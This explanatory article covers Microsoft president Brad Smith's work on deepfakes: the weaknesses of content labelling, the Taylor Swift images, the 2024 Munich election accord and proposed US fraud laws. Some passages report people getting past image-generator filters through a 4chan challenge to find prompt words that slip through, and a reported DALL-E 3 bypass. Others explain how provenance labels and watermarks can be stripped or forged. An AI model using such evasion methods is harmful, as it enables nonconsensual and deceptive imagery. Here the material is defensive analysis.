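# Brad Smith on deepfakes, elections and abusive AI-generated content

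## Deepfakes, content labelling and Smith's first warnings, 2023 to early 2024

A deepfake is a realistic recording or image, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows a person saying or doing things they did not say or do. Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, has warned about deepfakes in speeches, blog posts and testimony since 2023. He has called for labels on AI-generated media, cooperation among technology companies and new laws. He has focused mainly on elections but has also addressed fraud and nonconsensual sexual images.

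Smith has a stake in how the industry handles deepfakes. In his 2024 blog post *Meeting the moment*, he divided the industry into companies whose tools can create deepfakes and companies whose services can spread them, and wrote that Microsoft "works in both spaces." It hosts AI models on its Azure cloud platform, develops synthetic voices and offers image generators such as Microsoft Designer. It also runs LinkedIn and a gaming network. Any rule Smith proposes for the industry would therefore also apply to Microsoft, which helped to found the labelling standard he recommends.

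Smith described deepfakes of himself to show how cheap they had become. In 2023 Microsoft's AI for Good Lab used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to make videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin. He speaks no more than a few words of either language. Such videos combine a synthetic voice that sounds like the speaker's with lip movements that fit the new words. The $20 doesn't include the time of the lab's staff, who were specialists, so an amateur would probably have found it harder in 2023.

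Viewers are poor at spotting deepfakes. Microsoft's July 2024 white paper, *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, cites a study in which adults in the general population recognised a deepfake video as fake only 46% of the time. Students at Carnegie Mellon University did so 80% of the time, probably because they knew more about AI. If most people cannot tell by looking, they need some other signal, which labels could provide.

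### How labelling works and how it fails

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the weaknesses of each of the three main techniques. Because it is a Microsoft technical report, its long list of failures is more telling than the same list from a competitor would be.

Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records who made it, when, and with what tool. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded in 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic. The labels that users see are called Content Credentials. An image generator or camera first writes a manifest, a set of statements about the date, the tool and whether AI was used. The software then computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It adds the hash to the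 manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. A checking tool looks for the manifest, confirms that the signature comes from a signer on a trusted list, and recomputes the hash to see whether it matches.

A match shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. The picture could still be false, and so could the statements in the manifest, because the owner of a personal computer can alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest.

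Most failures need no such skill. A screenshot drops the manifest, and some social media sites delete it on upload. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter people from removing labels, a platform would have to treat a missing label as grounds for suspicion, which makes sense only if real photographs carry labels as well.

 

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis of the C2PA specifications, an attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed file without detection. Some checking tools that conform to the specifications also keep accepting credentials known to be compromised. This is partly because the specifications, to protect privacy, make it optional to check whether an issuer has revoked a credential. A false timestamp can do harm in politics, where an old photograph of a riot may pass for a current one.

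A watermark is part of the content itself. An encoder makes changes to the pixels or sound that are too slight for people to notice, and a decoder can read the pattern later, often even after someone has edited the file. The pattern holds little data, sometimes only an identification number that points to a fuller record elsewhere, but it survives most of the processing that strips a manifest. Detection is probabilistic, so a decoder will sometimes miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. Someone who works out the algorithm can also add the watermark to a genuine photograph. Releasing the decoder makes this easier, because an attacker can test one altered image after another against it, but if the decoder stays private, the public can't check for watermarks. Young and colleagues also cite recent work that erased watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality.

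Fingerprinting identifies a file without altering it. A company computes a "soft" hash, one that stays the same after small edits, and stores it in a database. It then computes the hashes of other files and looks for matches. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009, finds known images of child sexual abuse this way. A new deepfake will get past such a system unless somebody, perhaps the company whose tool produced it, has already stored its fingerprint. Two different images can also share a soft hash, either by chance or because an attacker made them match, so a person has to review important matches.

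Young and colleagues also considered a company that uses all three techniques together and links them in its databases. They assumed favourable conditions, with the company generating and signing the image on its own secure servers. Allowing for attacks and errors, they listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed. In 16 of these, the manifest was still attached and matched. In the other four, the watermark led the checker to a stored manifest that matched. The combinations are not equally likely, so 20 out of 60 is not a success rate, and for now most files will fail simply because nobody signed them. The test is also strict, because cropping a signed picture without signing it again breaks the hash match and lowers confidence.

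An accurate label can still mislead people. If someone uses an AI tool to retouch an unimportant corner of a genuine photograph, the tool correctly records that AI modified the image, but a crude checker may then label the whole photograph as AI-generated. A politician could discredit an embarrassing picture this way. Young and colleagues propose that checkers display the original and mark the edits, but platforms differ widely in what they show. When the researchers posted an image from Designer on several sites, LinkedIn displayed the image's credential automatically, whereas their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube relied on the user to opt in to an AI label.

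However well companies apply these methods, malicious images from open-source models will carry no marks, and Young and colleagues expect state attackers to be able to defeat all three techniques. The threat from state attackers bears directly on Smith's case for labelling, because he worried most about attacks by foreign governments.

### Smith's warnings in 2023

In a speech in Washington on 25 May 2023 about how to regulate AI, Smith said that deepfakes were his biggest concern about the technology, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2023). He put foreign influence operations first, meaning covert efforts by a state or its proxies to shape what the public of another country believes. Smith said that Russia, China and Iran were already engaged in such activities. He wanted people to be able to know when a photo or video is real and when AI has generated it. He also called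 for protection against the alteration of legitimate content "with an intent to deceive or defraud" (ChannelNews, *Microsoft Boss Says Deepfakes Are Biggest AI Concern*).

By November Smith had a programme for elections, which he announced with Teresa Hutson, the Microsoft vice president responsible for technology and fundamental rights. *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (Smith and Hutson, 2023) noted that more than two billion people would have the chance to vote over the following 14 months. On the same day the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks state-linked influence operations, warned in an assessment that several authoritarian governments might try to interfere.

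Smith and Hutson made five commitments. A tool called Content Credentials as a Service would let campaigns sign their own images and videos under the C2PA standard. A new team would advise campaigns on AI and security, and a hub would put election authorities in quick contact with Microsoft's security staff around polling day. The search engine Bing would direct voters to authoritative sources on how to vote. Microsoft also endorsed a bipartisan Senate bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The bill would ban materially deceptive AI-generated content that falsely depicts federal candidates in political ads, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms.

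The signing tool lets a candidate prove that a video is genuine. It does much less against a fake, because voters can draw a conclusion from a missing signature only if they know that the campaign signs everything. Smith and Hutson also overstated what the tool could do. They wrote that credentials travel with the content, "creating a permanent record and context wherever it's published," but a screenshot can remove them. Smith corrected this three months later, when he wrote on Microsoft's blog that provenance "is not sufficient by itself" because bad actors can strip it out. He recommended invisible watermarks and fingerprints as backup. In April 2024, Microsoft conceded in *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* that Content Credentials alone "are not a panacea."

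### Microsoft Designer and the Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter, where they drew millions of views and tens of thousands of reposts (Fortune, 2024). The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group that shared abusive images of women. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quoted 404 Media's finding that at least one of the group's tools was a free Microsoft image generator. The generator was Designer, which relies partly on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model.

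Microsoft first told 404 Media, in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, that it was investigating and that its code of conduct forbade such use. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it was "currently unclear where these images originated" and that the company had strengthened its safety systems. Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* quoted a further statement, in which Microsoft said it had been unable to reproduce the images. The company said its filters for explicit content had been running and that it had found no evidence so far that anyone had bypassed them, but that it had still tightened its filtering of text prompts. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told NBC that the episode was "alarming and terrible" and that "we have to act."

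On 5 February, Bloomberg Law's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) reported that the network analysis company Graphika had traced the Swift images to a challenge on the forum 4chan. For weeks, users had competed daily to find words that would get past the filters of popular image generators, including Designer and DALL-E. This makes Microsoft's denial less reassuring than it sounds, since a filter can work as designed and still miss a phrase that its designers did not foresee. Together, the reports make a good case that people used Designer to produce sexual images of celebrities, but they do not establish that the Swift images on X came from it.

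Provenance metadata might have settled the matter. Microsoft said Designer had automatically attached it to DALL-E 3 images since the end of 2023, so pictures from Designer should have started with a signed record of their origin. Copies shared on Telegram and X could easily have lost that record.

A Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, said he had warned the company weeks earlier. In a 30 January letter to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general, obtained by GeekWire, Jones wrote that he had found a way around DALL-E 3's safeguards in early December. He reported it internally on 1 December. The security team closed the case the same day and suggested that he contact OpenAI, which he did on 9 December. After hearing nothing, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn on 14 December urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. His manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department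 wanted the post deleted, and he deleted it. Microsoft and OpenAI both replied that they had investigated and that his technique did not bypass their safety filters. In March, Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the faults in Microsoft's version, Fortune (2024) reported.

### The six focus areas of 13 February 2024

Two weeks after Nadella's interview, Smith set out Microsoft's position in *Combating abusive AI-generated content* (2024), listing six areas of work. The first was a "strong safety architecture" in the AI products. This meant having staff attack the system to find its weaknesses, using classifiers to catch abuse early, blocking abusive prompts, running automated tests and quickly banning offenders. The second area was durable provenance and watermarking, which Microsoft was extending to all its image tools.

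Third, Microsoft would remove deceptive and abusive content from its consumer services, including LinkedIn and its gaming network. Smith wrote that the company would protect free expression, but that this protection should not cover someone who fakes a voice to cheat an elderly person out of money, alters a candidate's words to deceive the public, or distributes pornography of people who did not consent.

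The other three areas depended on people outside the company. Smith wanted to cooperate with other firms, governments and civil society, modelled on earlier work against violent extremism and child abuse. He also wanted new laws, though he did not yet name a bill or propose a penalty. Finally, he wanted public education to teach people to doubt video and audio, as many had learned to doubt text online.

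Smith did not mention the Swift images or the reports about Designer, as Neowin's *Microsoft President Brad Smith outlines how it will fight "abusive AI-generated content"* pointed out. He named Designer only as a product that already used provenance technology. But the first of his six areas, which included blocked prompts and constant testing, was the most directly relevant to what had happened in January. A voter can learn from a label that a candidate's speech is fake, but a label does little for a woman whose face is in a pornographic image, because the humiliation does not depend on anyone believing the picture is real.

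## The Munich accord on deceptive AI election content and how it was kept

On 16 February 2024, three days after Smith set out his six areas of work, Microsoft and 19 other companies announced a pact on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political and military leaders. The first signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The list later grew to 27, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. Microsoft owns two of the other signatories, LinkedIn and GitHub. O'Brien and Swenson (2024), in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, called X's signature a surprise because its owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its moderation teams. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign.

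How much Smith did to bring about the accord is unclear. On Microsoft's blog, he traced it to the end of 2023, when he said deepfakes were a growing topic in capitals around the world but too few people were doing enough about them, especially together. He wrote that the need for urgency had "sparked the collaborative work" and praised people at many companies, without claiming that he or Microsoft had led them. O'Brien and Swenson wrote that several major platforms "helped broker" the agreement. The Munich Security Conference (2024) said it had offered the companies a platform, and it later coordinated the signatories as the accord's "Convener." Smith was clearly one of several sponsors, but these accounts don't show that he wrote the text or recruited the other companies.

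### What the companies agreed to

The pact concerns what the signatories called Deceptive AI Election Content. The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines this as convincing images, video or sound made with AI that deceptively misrepresent how a candidate, an election official or one of the "other key stakeholders in a democratic election" looks, sounds or behaves. The definition also covers such content when it gives voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote.

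That definition doesn't cover text, so it excludes an AI-written news story about a candidate or a chatbot's wrong answer about polling hours. A convincing AI video of burning ballots might not count either if it showed no key figure and contained nothing about how to vote. The signatories acknowledged that "cheapfakes," which people make with ordinary editing, can serve the same purposes, but they made no commitments about them.

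The signatories also exempted models meant for research or mainly for business customers. Microsoft still attached Content Credentials to the images its business customers generated through Azure, though the exemption seems to have allowed it to leave them unmarked.

The companies made eight commitments, which ran "through 2024." Smith sorted them into three groups. The first two commitments were meant to make deepfakes harder to create with legitimate tools. Companies would develop technology such as watermarks, signed metadata and classifiers, and would assess their models for election risks. Smith expected hostile states to build their own tools, so the third to fifth commitments dealt with detecting and responding to deepfakes, including by sharing good practice across the industry. The last three covered transparency and public resilience. Companies would tell the public what they were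 doing, keep talking to civil society and outside experts, and support public education.

Some of the accord's commitments are weakly worded. Companies would be "working toward" attaching machine-readable marks to AI content, "seeking to detect" deceptive content on their platforms, and "seeking to appropriately address" what they found. A platform that looked for deepfakes and missed nearly all of them could still claim to have kept its commitment. The commitments to assess models and inform the public are firmer, though the companies set no standard for either. O'Brien and Swenson pointed out that no company committed to ban or remove deepfakes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told them that each company had its own content policies and that the accord was not meant to impose "a straitjacket on everybody."

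### Smith's case and the critics

Smith's main argument for a voluntary pact was that time was short. He counted elections in more than 65 countries from the start of March to the end of the year, and Congress had not yet passed a law on AI in politics. He also thought the makers of AI tools and the services where deepfakes spread had to act together, and he pointed to Microsoft's earlier work against counterfeit CD-ROMs.

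Smith wrote that attackers would adapt and that the industry could not protect elections by itself. Even if it could, he wrote, "it wouldn't be proper," since "no one elected any tech executive or company to lead any country." He repeated his call for new laws. The next day he told a panel in Munich that the aim was to manage the problem and that solving it completely was probably impossible, according to GZERO Media's *How to protect elections in the age of AI* (2024). GZERO ran the event in partnership with Microsoft.

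Nora Benavidez, senior counsel at the advocacy group Free Press, criticized the accord in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024). She said that technology companies pledge themselves to vague democratic standards at every election and then fail to deliver fully. Free Press had some evidence for this, having counted 17 policies protecting users and elections that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023. The three companies also laid off more than 40,000 people in that period. Benavidez wanted human moderators who understood local languages, and argued that "you can't simply tech around this problem." Free Press had not examined Microsoft, so its count is little evidence of how Microsoft behaved, but it does show how easily a platform can withdraw a voluntary promise.

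Others objected mainly to the wording. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, said the lack of specificity "means we really have no idea what its signers will do." Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told O'Brien and Swenson that the language was weaker than one might have expected. Orey also gave the companies some credit because they have an interest in keeping their tools out of election scandals.

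O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness had probably helped to win over such a varied group, and it is hard to imagine X agreeing to a duty to remove content. Smith agreed with the critics that voluntary action was not enough. But he and the other signatories had set no figures or tests that an outsider could use at the end of 2024 to judge whether they had kept their promises.

### What Microsoft promised and what it delivered

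Smith's promises on launch day were more specific than the accord. He said Microsoft would open a web page where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves, and in March would launch Content Credentials as a Service, the signing tool he had announced the previous November. Microsoft would also publish an annual transparency report and a policy for removing deceptive AI election content from its services, with a quick appeals process for users who thought it had removed something by mistake.

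The reporting page opened immediately, but it covered only content on Microsoft's own services, which are not the main places where political videos spread. Microsoft later said the page took reports around the clock, but in its accounts to the Senate and on the accord's website it did not say how many reports it had received or how many fakes it had removed.

Smith had offered the signing tool to candidates "around the world," but the pilot Microsoft announced in April was open only to campaigns in the United States and the European Union, along with election authorities and selected news organisations elsewhere. Truepic, another signatory, helped build a phone app for the tool. Microsoft also released a public tool for checking whether a file has credentials. The company named Arizona's secretary of state as someone able to sign official images, but did not say how many campaigns had used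 the service.

Microsoft wrote the removal policy. In a reply to questions from Senator Mark Warner, Microsoft (2024) quoted its rule against "the creation or dissemination of deceptive generative AI election content," which is stricter than anything in the accord. LinkedIn's version is a little looser because it allows realistic fakes if the poster clearly discloses them as fake. Microsoft did not mention the appeals process in its reply.

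The annual transparency report may never have appeared. Smith had said it would set out Microsoft's policies and give data on how the company applied them. The Brennan Center (2025) reviewed three sets of statements by Microsoft, the last a response to a request made in December 2024, and found no mention of published reports on removing deceptive AI election content. The center checked only those statements and the pages they linked to, so it could have missed a report, though Microsoft would have had good reason to mention one.

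Microsoft gave far more detail about training and public education. In September, Smith (2024) told the Senate Intelligence Committee in *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries* that the company had held more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants. That was far more than the nearly 1,000 participants Microsoft had expected in the spring to reach by the US election. The sessions explained how opponents might use deepfakes against a campaign and what tools Microsoft offered in response. Some took place at the Republican and Democratic conventions.

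Microsoft ran a campaign called "Check, Recheck, Vote" in the EU and later in the United States, along with public awareness campaigns in France and Britain. It urged people to find trusted sources and to pause before sharing. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) repeats the figures Smith gave the Senate: more than 350 million people reached outside the United States, with almost three million engagements, and over six million reached in the newly begun US campaign, with more than 30,000 engagements. The larger figure may count views rather than individual people. It equals about two-thirds of the population of the EU and Britain, including children, and the Brennan Center recorded it as "impressions," which count each time an advertisement appears. Either way, there was less than one engagement for every hundred people or views. Microsoft did not report whether anyone became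 better at spotting fakes.

Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a $2 million fund for AI education, which gave grants to recipients including an AARP programme for older adults. GitHub, where developers share code, banned projects designed to produce disinformation or nonconsensual sexual images and took action against some of them.

Sharing information with competitors was harder. Smith had promised to tell the rest of the industry about the deepfakes Microsoft found. When Warner asked whether the company would join a common database of harmful content, Microsoft did not say yes or no, but described the existing databases for child abuse and terrorist material and noted that they depend on clear, shared definitions of harmful content. The accord let each company keep its own content policies, so the companies would struggle to agree on such a definition for political deepfakes.

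### Warner's letters and the Brennan Center's assessment

Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, issued a joint statement with the Republican Lindsey Graham supporting the accord on the day it launched (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024). By May, policymakers and researchers were warning that they had not seen enough concrete action, CyberScoop reported. Warner wrote to the signatories that month with detailed questions about labels, detection, reporting tools and work with campaigns.

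Nineteen of the 24 companies Warner wrote to had replied by August, according to Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024). The Augusta Free Press (2024) reported that he found clear policies against misuse and some testing before release, but too little detail about how companies enforced those policies and too few resources for enforcing them.

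The fullest review came a year after the launch, in the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The center compared each company's statements with the eight commitments, using the replies to Warner, the updates that companies posted on the accord's website in September 2024, and answers to its own request that December. It rated each company as having met, partly met, or not met each commitment, and the last rating included companies that gave no information. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the researchers assumed good faith and did not verify what companies told them. A good rating therefore means that a company described specific and relevant actions, whether or not they worked.

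Even on those generous terms the results were patchy. While 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, fewer than half posted an update on the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average, companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments. Microsoft was one of six that responded on all three occasions. Its overall rating on each commitment is the best of the three it received:

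| Commitment | Reply to Warner | Accord website | Reply to Brennan Center | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology to reduce risks | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| 2. Assess models for election risks | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 3. Detect deceptive content | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| 4. Address the content found | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 5. Share practices across the industry | Met | Met | Partly met | Met |
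| 6. Inform the public | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| 7. Engage with civil society and experts | Met | Partly met | Met | Met |
| 8. Support public awareness | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Microsoft's six out of eight is a good score compared with the rest of the group, though OpenAI met all eight commitments. Microsoft fell short on the two with the firmest wording. The rating on model assessment shows only that the company did not describe any election-risk evaluations of its existing models. It may well have carried some out, since Smith had promised continual testing of its AI services, and Warner did not ask directly about such evaluations in his questions. But Anthropic described tests for election misuse in its reply to Warner, and Microsoft had two more chances to do the same.

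The Brennan Center put much of the blame on the accord. It did not require companies to report, set no agreed measures for them to report against, and gave outside groups no right to audit them. Signatories could therefore gain goodwill by signing without accounting for what they did next. The center recommended that any future accord include independent audits, paid for from a fund to which every signatory would contribute.

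### After the 2024 elections

The commitments lapsed at the end of 2024. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) argued for a longer-term replacement, with permanent election staff and regular figures on how companies enforce their rules. In February 2025, the conference and the Democracy and Culture Foundation brought together 25 people from companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the accord's future. True Media, a signatory that offered free deepfake checks with Microsoft's support, had closed in January.

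The accord seems to have had no successor for the elections of 2025 or 2026. In March 2026, before the US midterms, Senator Mark Warner sent Microsoft and 16 other companies a new list of measures against manipulated media. This was one senator's non-binding request, in which he wrote that the private sector could "dramatically shape the usage and wider impact of these technologies" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The recipients included Midjourney, which had not signed the 2024 accord.

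Three months later, 24 civil rights, voting and other advocacy groups asked technology companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections, which suggests that the companies had not already renewed it. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), the groups complained that several platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous year and a half. They also asked that chatbots send people with questions about voting to official or trusted nonpartisan sources instead of answering, a measure the accord had left out.

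Smith returned to Munich in February 2026 with a new industry pact on other matters. According to GZERO Media (2026), the 16 companies in his Trusted Tech Alliance committed to secure technology flows across borders, ethical governance and stronger data protection.

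## The July 2024 white paper, the proposed deepfake fraud law and what Congress did

The Munich accord bound only the companies that chose to sign it, and Smith had said from the start that laws would have to follow. On 30 July 2024 he set out which laws he wanted in his foreword to Microsoft's white paper on abusive AI-generated content. The detailed proposals in the rest of the paper are the company's.

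### Four harms and three priorities

Microsoft sorted the abuse of synthetic content, its term for any media that AI has generated or altered, into four kinds. Its main example of fraud was a case in which an employee in Hong Kong sent criminals $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Microsoft also reported that the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023. That was a tiny part of the year's 36 million reports, but Microsoft feared that large numbers of synthetic images would slow the search for real children.

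The election case came from Slovakia, where a fake recording of the candidate Michal Šimečka boasting about rigging the vote spread two days before the 2023 election. His opponent won by five points, though Microsoft accepted that nobody could show the recording had decided the result. The fourth harm was non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, was 24 when a deepfake sex video of her spread shortly before an election in 2022. She won narrowly, but strangers sent her violent messages and propositioned her in the street.

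Smith had three priorities. He asked Congress to pass a "deepfake fraud statute" and to require AI companies to label synthetic content. He also wanted federal and state laws on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery to cover AI-generated images. In a Microsoft blog post accompanying the paper, he called the fraud statute "one of the most important things the U.S. can do."

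When Smith testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September, he repeated the first two requests almost word for word but replaced the third with the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. He probably made the change because the hearing was about foreign interference in elections. As a result, his written testimony didn't ask the senators for anything on sexual images.

Microsoft later published a British edition, with a foreword by Hugh Milward, its vice president for external affairs in the UK. It covers the same four harms with local examples, including a Starling Bank survey in which 28% of UK adults said an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year.

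### How the fraud statute would work

Microsoft modeled its proposed law on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2010, which makes it a crime to cause a caller identification service to send "misleading or inaccurate" information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain anything of value. Microsoft called the act a "useful, albeit imperfect template" and suggested banning "the knowing transmission of synthetic content" with any of the same three intentions.

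Offenders would face criminal penalties, and courts could seize their property or order them to stop. Microsoft did not suggest a prison term or a maximum fine. The Justice Department would prosecute, and either the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would handle civil enforcement. State attorneys general could also sue, and the federal agency could intervene in their cases. States could still pass their own laws against synthetic fraud.

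Microsoft's proposed offence is modelled on the Caller ID Act but omits the Act's requirement that the information be misleading or inaccurate. Microsoft introduced it as a ban on "deceptive content," but the proposed wording requires only that the content be synthetic. It could arguably cover someone who posted an obvious AI cartoon to damage a politician, so Congress would have to add a requirement that the content be deceptive.

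### The Hong Kong fraud and the Biden robocall

Two cases from January 2024 show what the wording would cover. In Hong Kong, someone claiming to be a multinational company's chief financial officer in Britain messaged an employee. The employee joined a video call with what appeared to be the officer and other colleagues, all deepfakes the criminals had made from public video. He followed their instructions and sent money to several bank accounts.

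The Hong Kong theft easily fits the proposed offence, since the criminals knowingly used synthetic video to steal. But ordinary fraud law covers it just as well, and neither law is much use unless the police can find the criminals and bring them to court. An American statute might not apply at all unless some part of the theft took place in the United States.

The second case would be harder to prosecute. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the call, said he wanted to warn people about AI. He wasn't trying to take the voters' money, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the words "cause harm" and prove that he meant to harm voters by keeping them at home.

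In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, the law Microsoft had used as its model. He had violated it by making voters' phones display a number that belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The act requires one of the same three intentions as Microsoft's proposal, so the fine suggests that a regulator would read "cause harm" broadly enough to protect voters. A jury may be less willing to do so, since New Hampshire jurors acquitted Kramer in June 2025 on every count of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Those charges rested on different state laws, so the verdict is only a rough guide to how Microsoft's version would fare.

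### What it would add, and whether it would survive in court

Federal law already makes it a crime to use electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. This offence, wire fraud, carries up to 20 years in prison, whatever tools the fraudster uses. Microsoft conceded that Congress could amend existing fraud laws, but thought a separate statute would be more comprehensive.

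The criminal half of the proposal therefore adds little in cases of theft. The civil half adds more, because state attorneys general, who cannot prosecute federal wire fraud, could sue under the new statute. The FTC could also act against more kinds of impersonation. A rule it published in March 2024 bans posing as a business or one of its officers, which would cover a fake finance chief, but the text Microsoft quoted would not cover a scammer who clones the voice of a victim's daughter.

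That kind of scam is a real problem. *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, describes a Senate hearing that July on a fake kidnapping in which criminals cloned a daughter's voice to demand a ransom. "It was absolutely her voice," Deborah Del Mastro told the senators. A figure given at the hearing put older Americans' losses to scams in 2025 at $7.7 billion. Neither that figure nor the $2.7 billion in Microsoft's paper for imposter scams in 2023 separates scams that used AI from those that did not, so neither shows how much a deepfake law could save.

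The words "cause harm" are the most likely to fail under the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The justices in the majority refused to treat false speech as unprotected merely because it is false, but they accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or other benefits. Two of Microsoft's three intentions fall within that exception. "Harm" could mean anything from financial loss to a lost election, and a court would probably require a narrower definition before allowing prosecutors to apply it to political speech. Caller ID is an easier case because a phone number expresses no opinion.

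The statute would make the sender liable. A company whose tool produced the fake normally would not be liable, because it would not have intended to defraud anyone. This suits Microsoft, which sells such tools, but the distinction is reasonable, since a forger is more to blame than the maker of the printer. Microsoft did accept some duties for toolmakers. It wanted Congress to make them label their output, and it backed a bill on sexual deepfakes that could hold AI services liable unless they had made good-faith efforts to prevent abuse. On AI robocalls, it preferred enforcement by regulators and attorneys general, arguing that class actions could lead to "conflicting or extreme outcomes."

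### The fraud bills in Congress

In November 2024, Representatives Ted Lieu and Kevin Kiley took up the idea with a bill to raise the maximum penalties for wire fraud, mail fraud, bank fraud and money laundering committed with AI, as reported in MeriTalk's *House Bill Would Boost Penalties for AI Driven Fraud*. Lieu introduced another bill a year later with Neal Dunn of Florida. It would set maximum fines of $1 million to $2 million and prison terms of 20 to 30 years, according to *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025) on Lieu's website. The prison terms are close to the existing limits for wire and bank fraud, so the fines would change more.

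The closest match to Smith's request came on 4 March 2026, when Senators Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*. It would create a separate offence, as Microsoft had wanted, but a narrower one:

| | Microsoft's 2024 suggestion | AI Fraud Accountability Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Any synthetic content | Audio or images that a reasonable person could not tell from a real person, whether the person exists or not |
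| Intention | To defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value | To defraud someone of money, documents or something of value |
| Maximum prison term | None suggested | Three years |
| Civil enforcement | FCC or FTC, and state attorneys general | FTC |
| Free speech | No specific exception | Protects parody, satire, journalism and other First Amendment rights |

The senators dropped "cause harm," which removes most of the constitutional risk but also means the bill would not cover the Biden robocall. The bill would not cover forged documents either, though Smith's foreword had listed "a doctored government document" among the things people could now fake with AI. It would also give no new power to sue to state attorneys general, whom Smith had specifically wanted to help.

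The bill improves on Microsoft's outline in one respect, its handling of foreign fraud. It would apply to offences committed abroad, require the FTC to list the ten foreign countries where the most such fraud against Americans begins, and let the agency seek cooperation agreements with them. These provisions may do more good than the new offence itself, because many scammers work from overseas and a three-year maximum sentence would do little to deter someone who already risks 20 years for wire fraud.

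Smith endorsed the bill anyway. "We strongly support this legislation," he said in a statement printed in the Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026). He did not mention the missing powers for the states. The Bank Policy Institute, the National Consumers League and AARP, which represents older Americans, also supported the bill.

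The best defence of a separate offence came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. In *The AI Fraud Accountability Act Makes Clear That If You Use AI*, the announcement of the House version by Congressman Vern Buchanan's office, the group argued that lawmakers had not written the existing fraud laws with quick, cheap copies of voices and faces in mind. It praised the bill for being narrow and for giving the FTC clear authority. The point about the FTC is sound, but the argument about existing law is weaker because a fraudster who clones a voice to steal money is already breaking that law.

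On 3 August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both fraud bills as introduced, with no further progress. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Other members of Congress wanted to put duties on platforms. The NO FAKES Act would give people a right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance, and platforms would have to remove unlicensed copies, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, although a few senators raised First Amendment concerns that they hoped to resolve before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Steptoe's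 tracker still listed the bill as only introduced in August, so it could have missed committee votes on the fraud bills too. A separate proposal, the SCAM Act, would make platforms take reasonable steps to keep fraudulent advertisements off their sites.

### Compulsory labels

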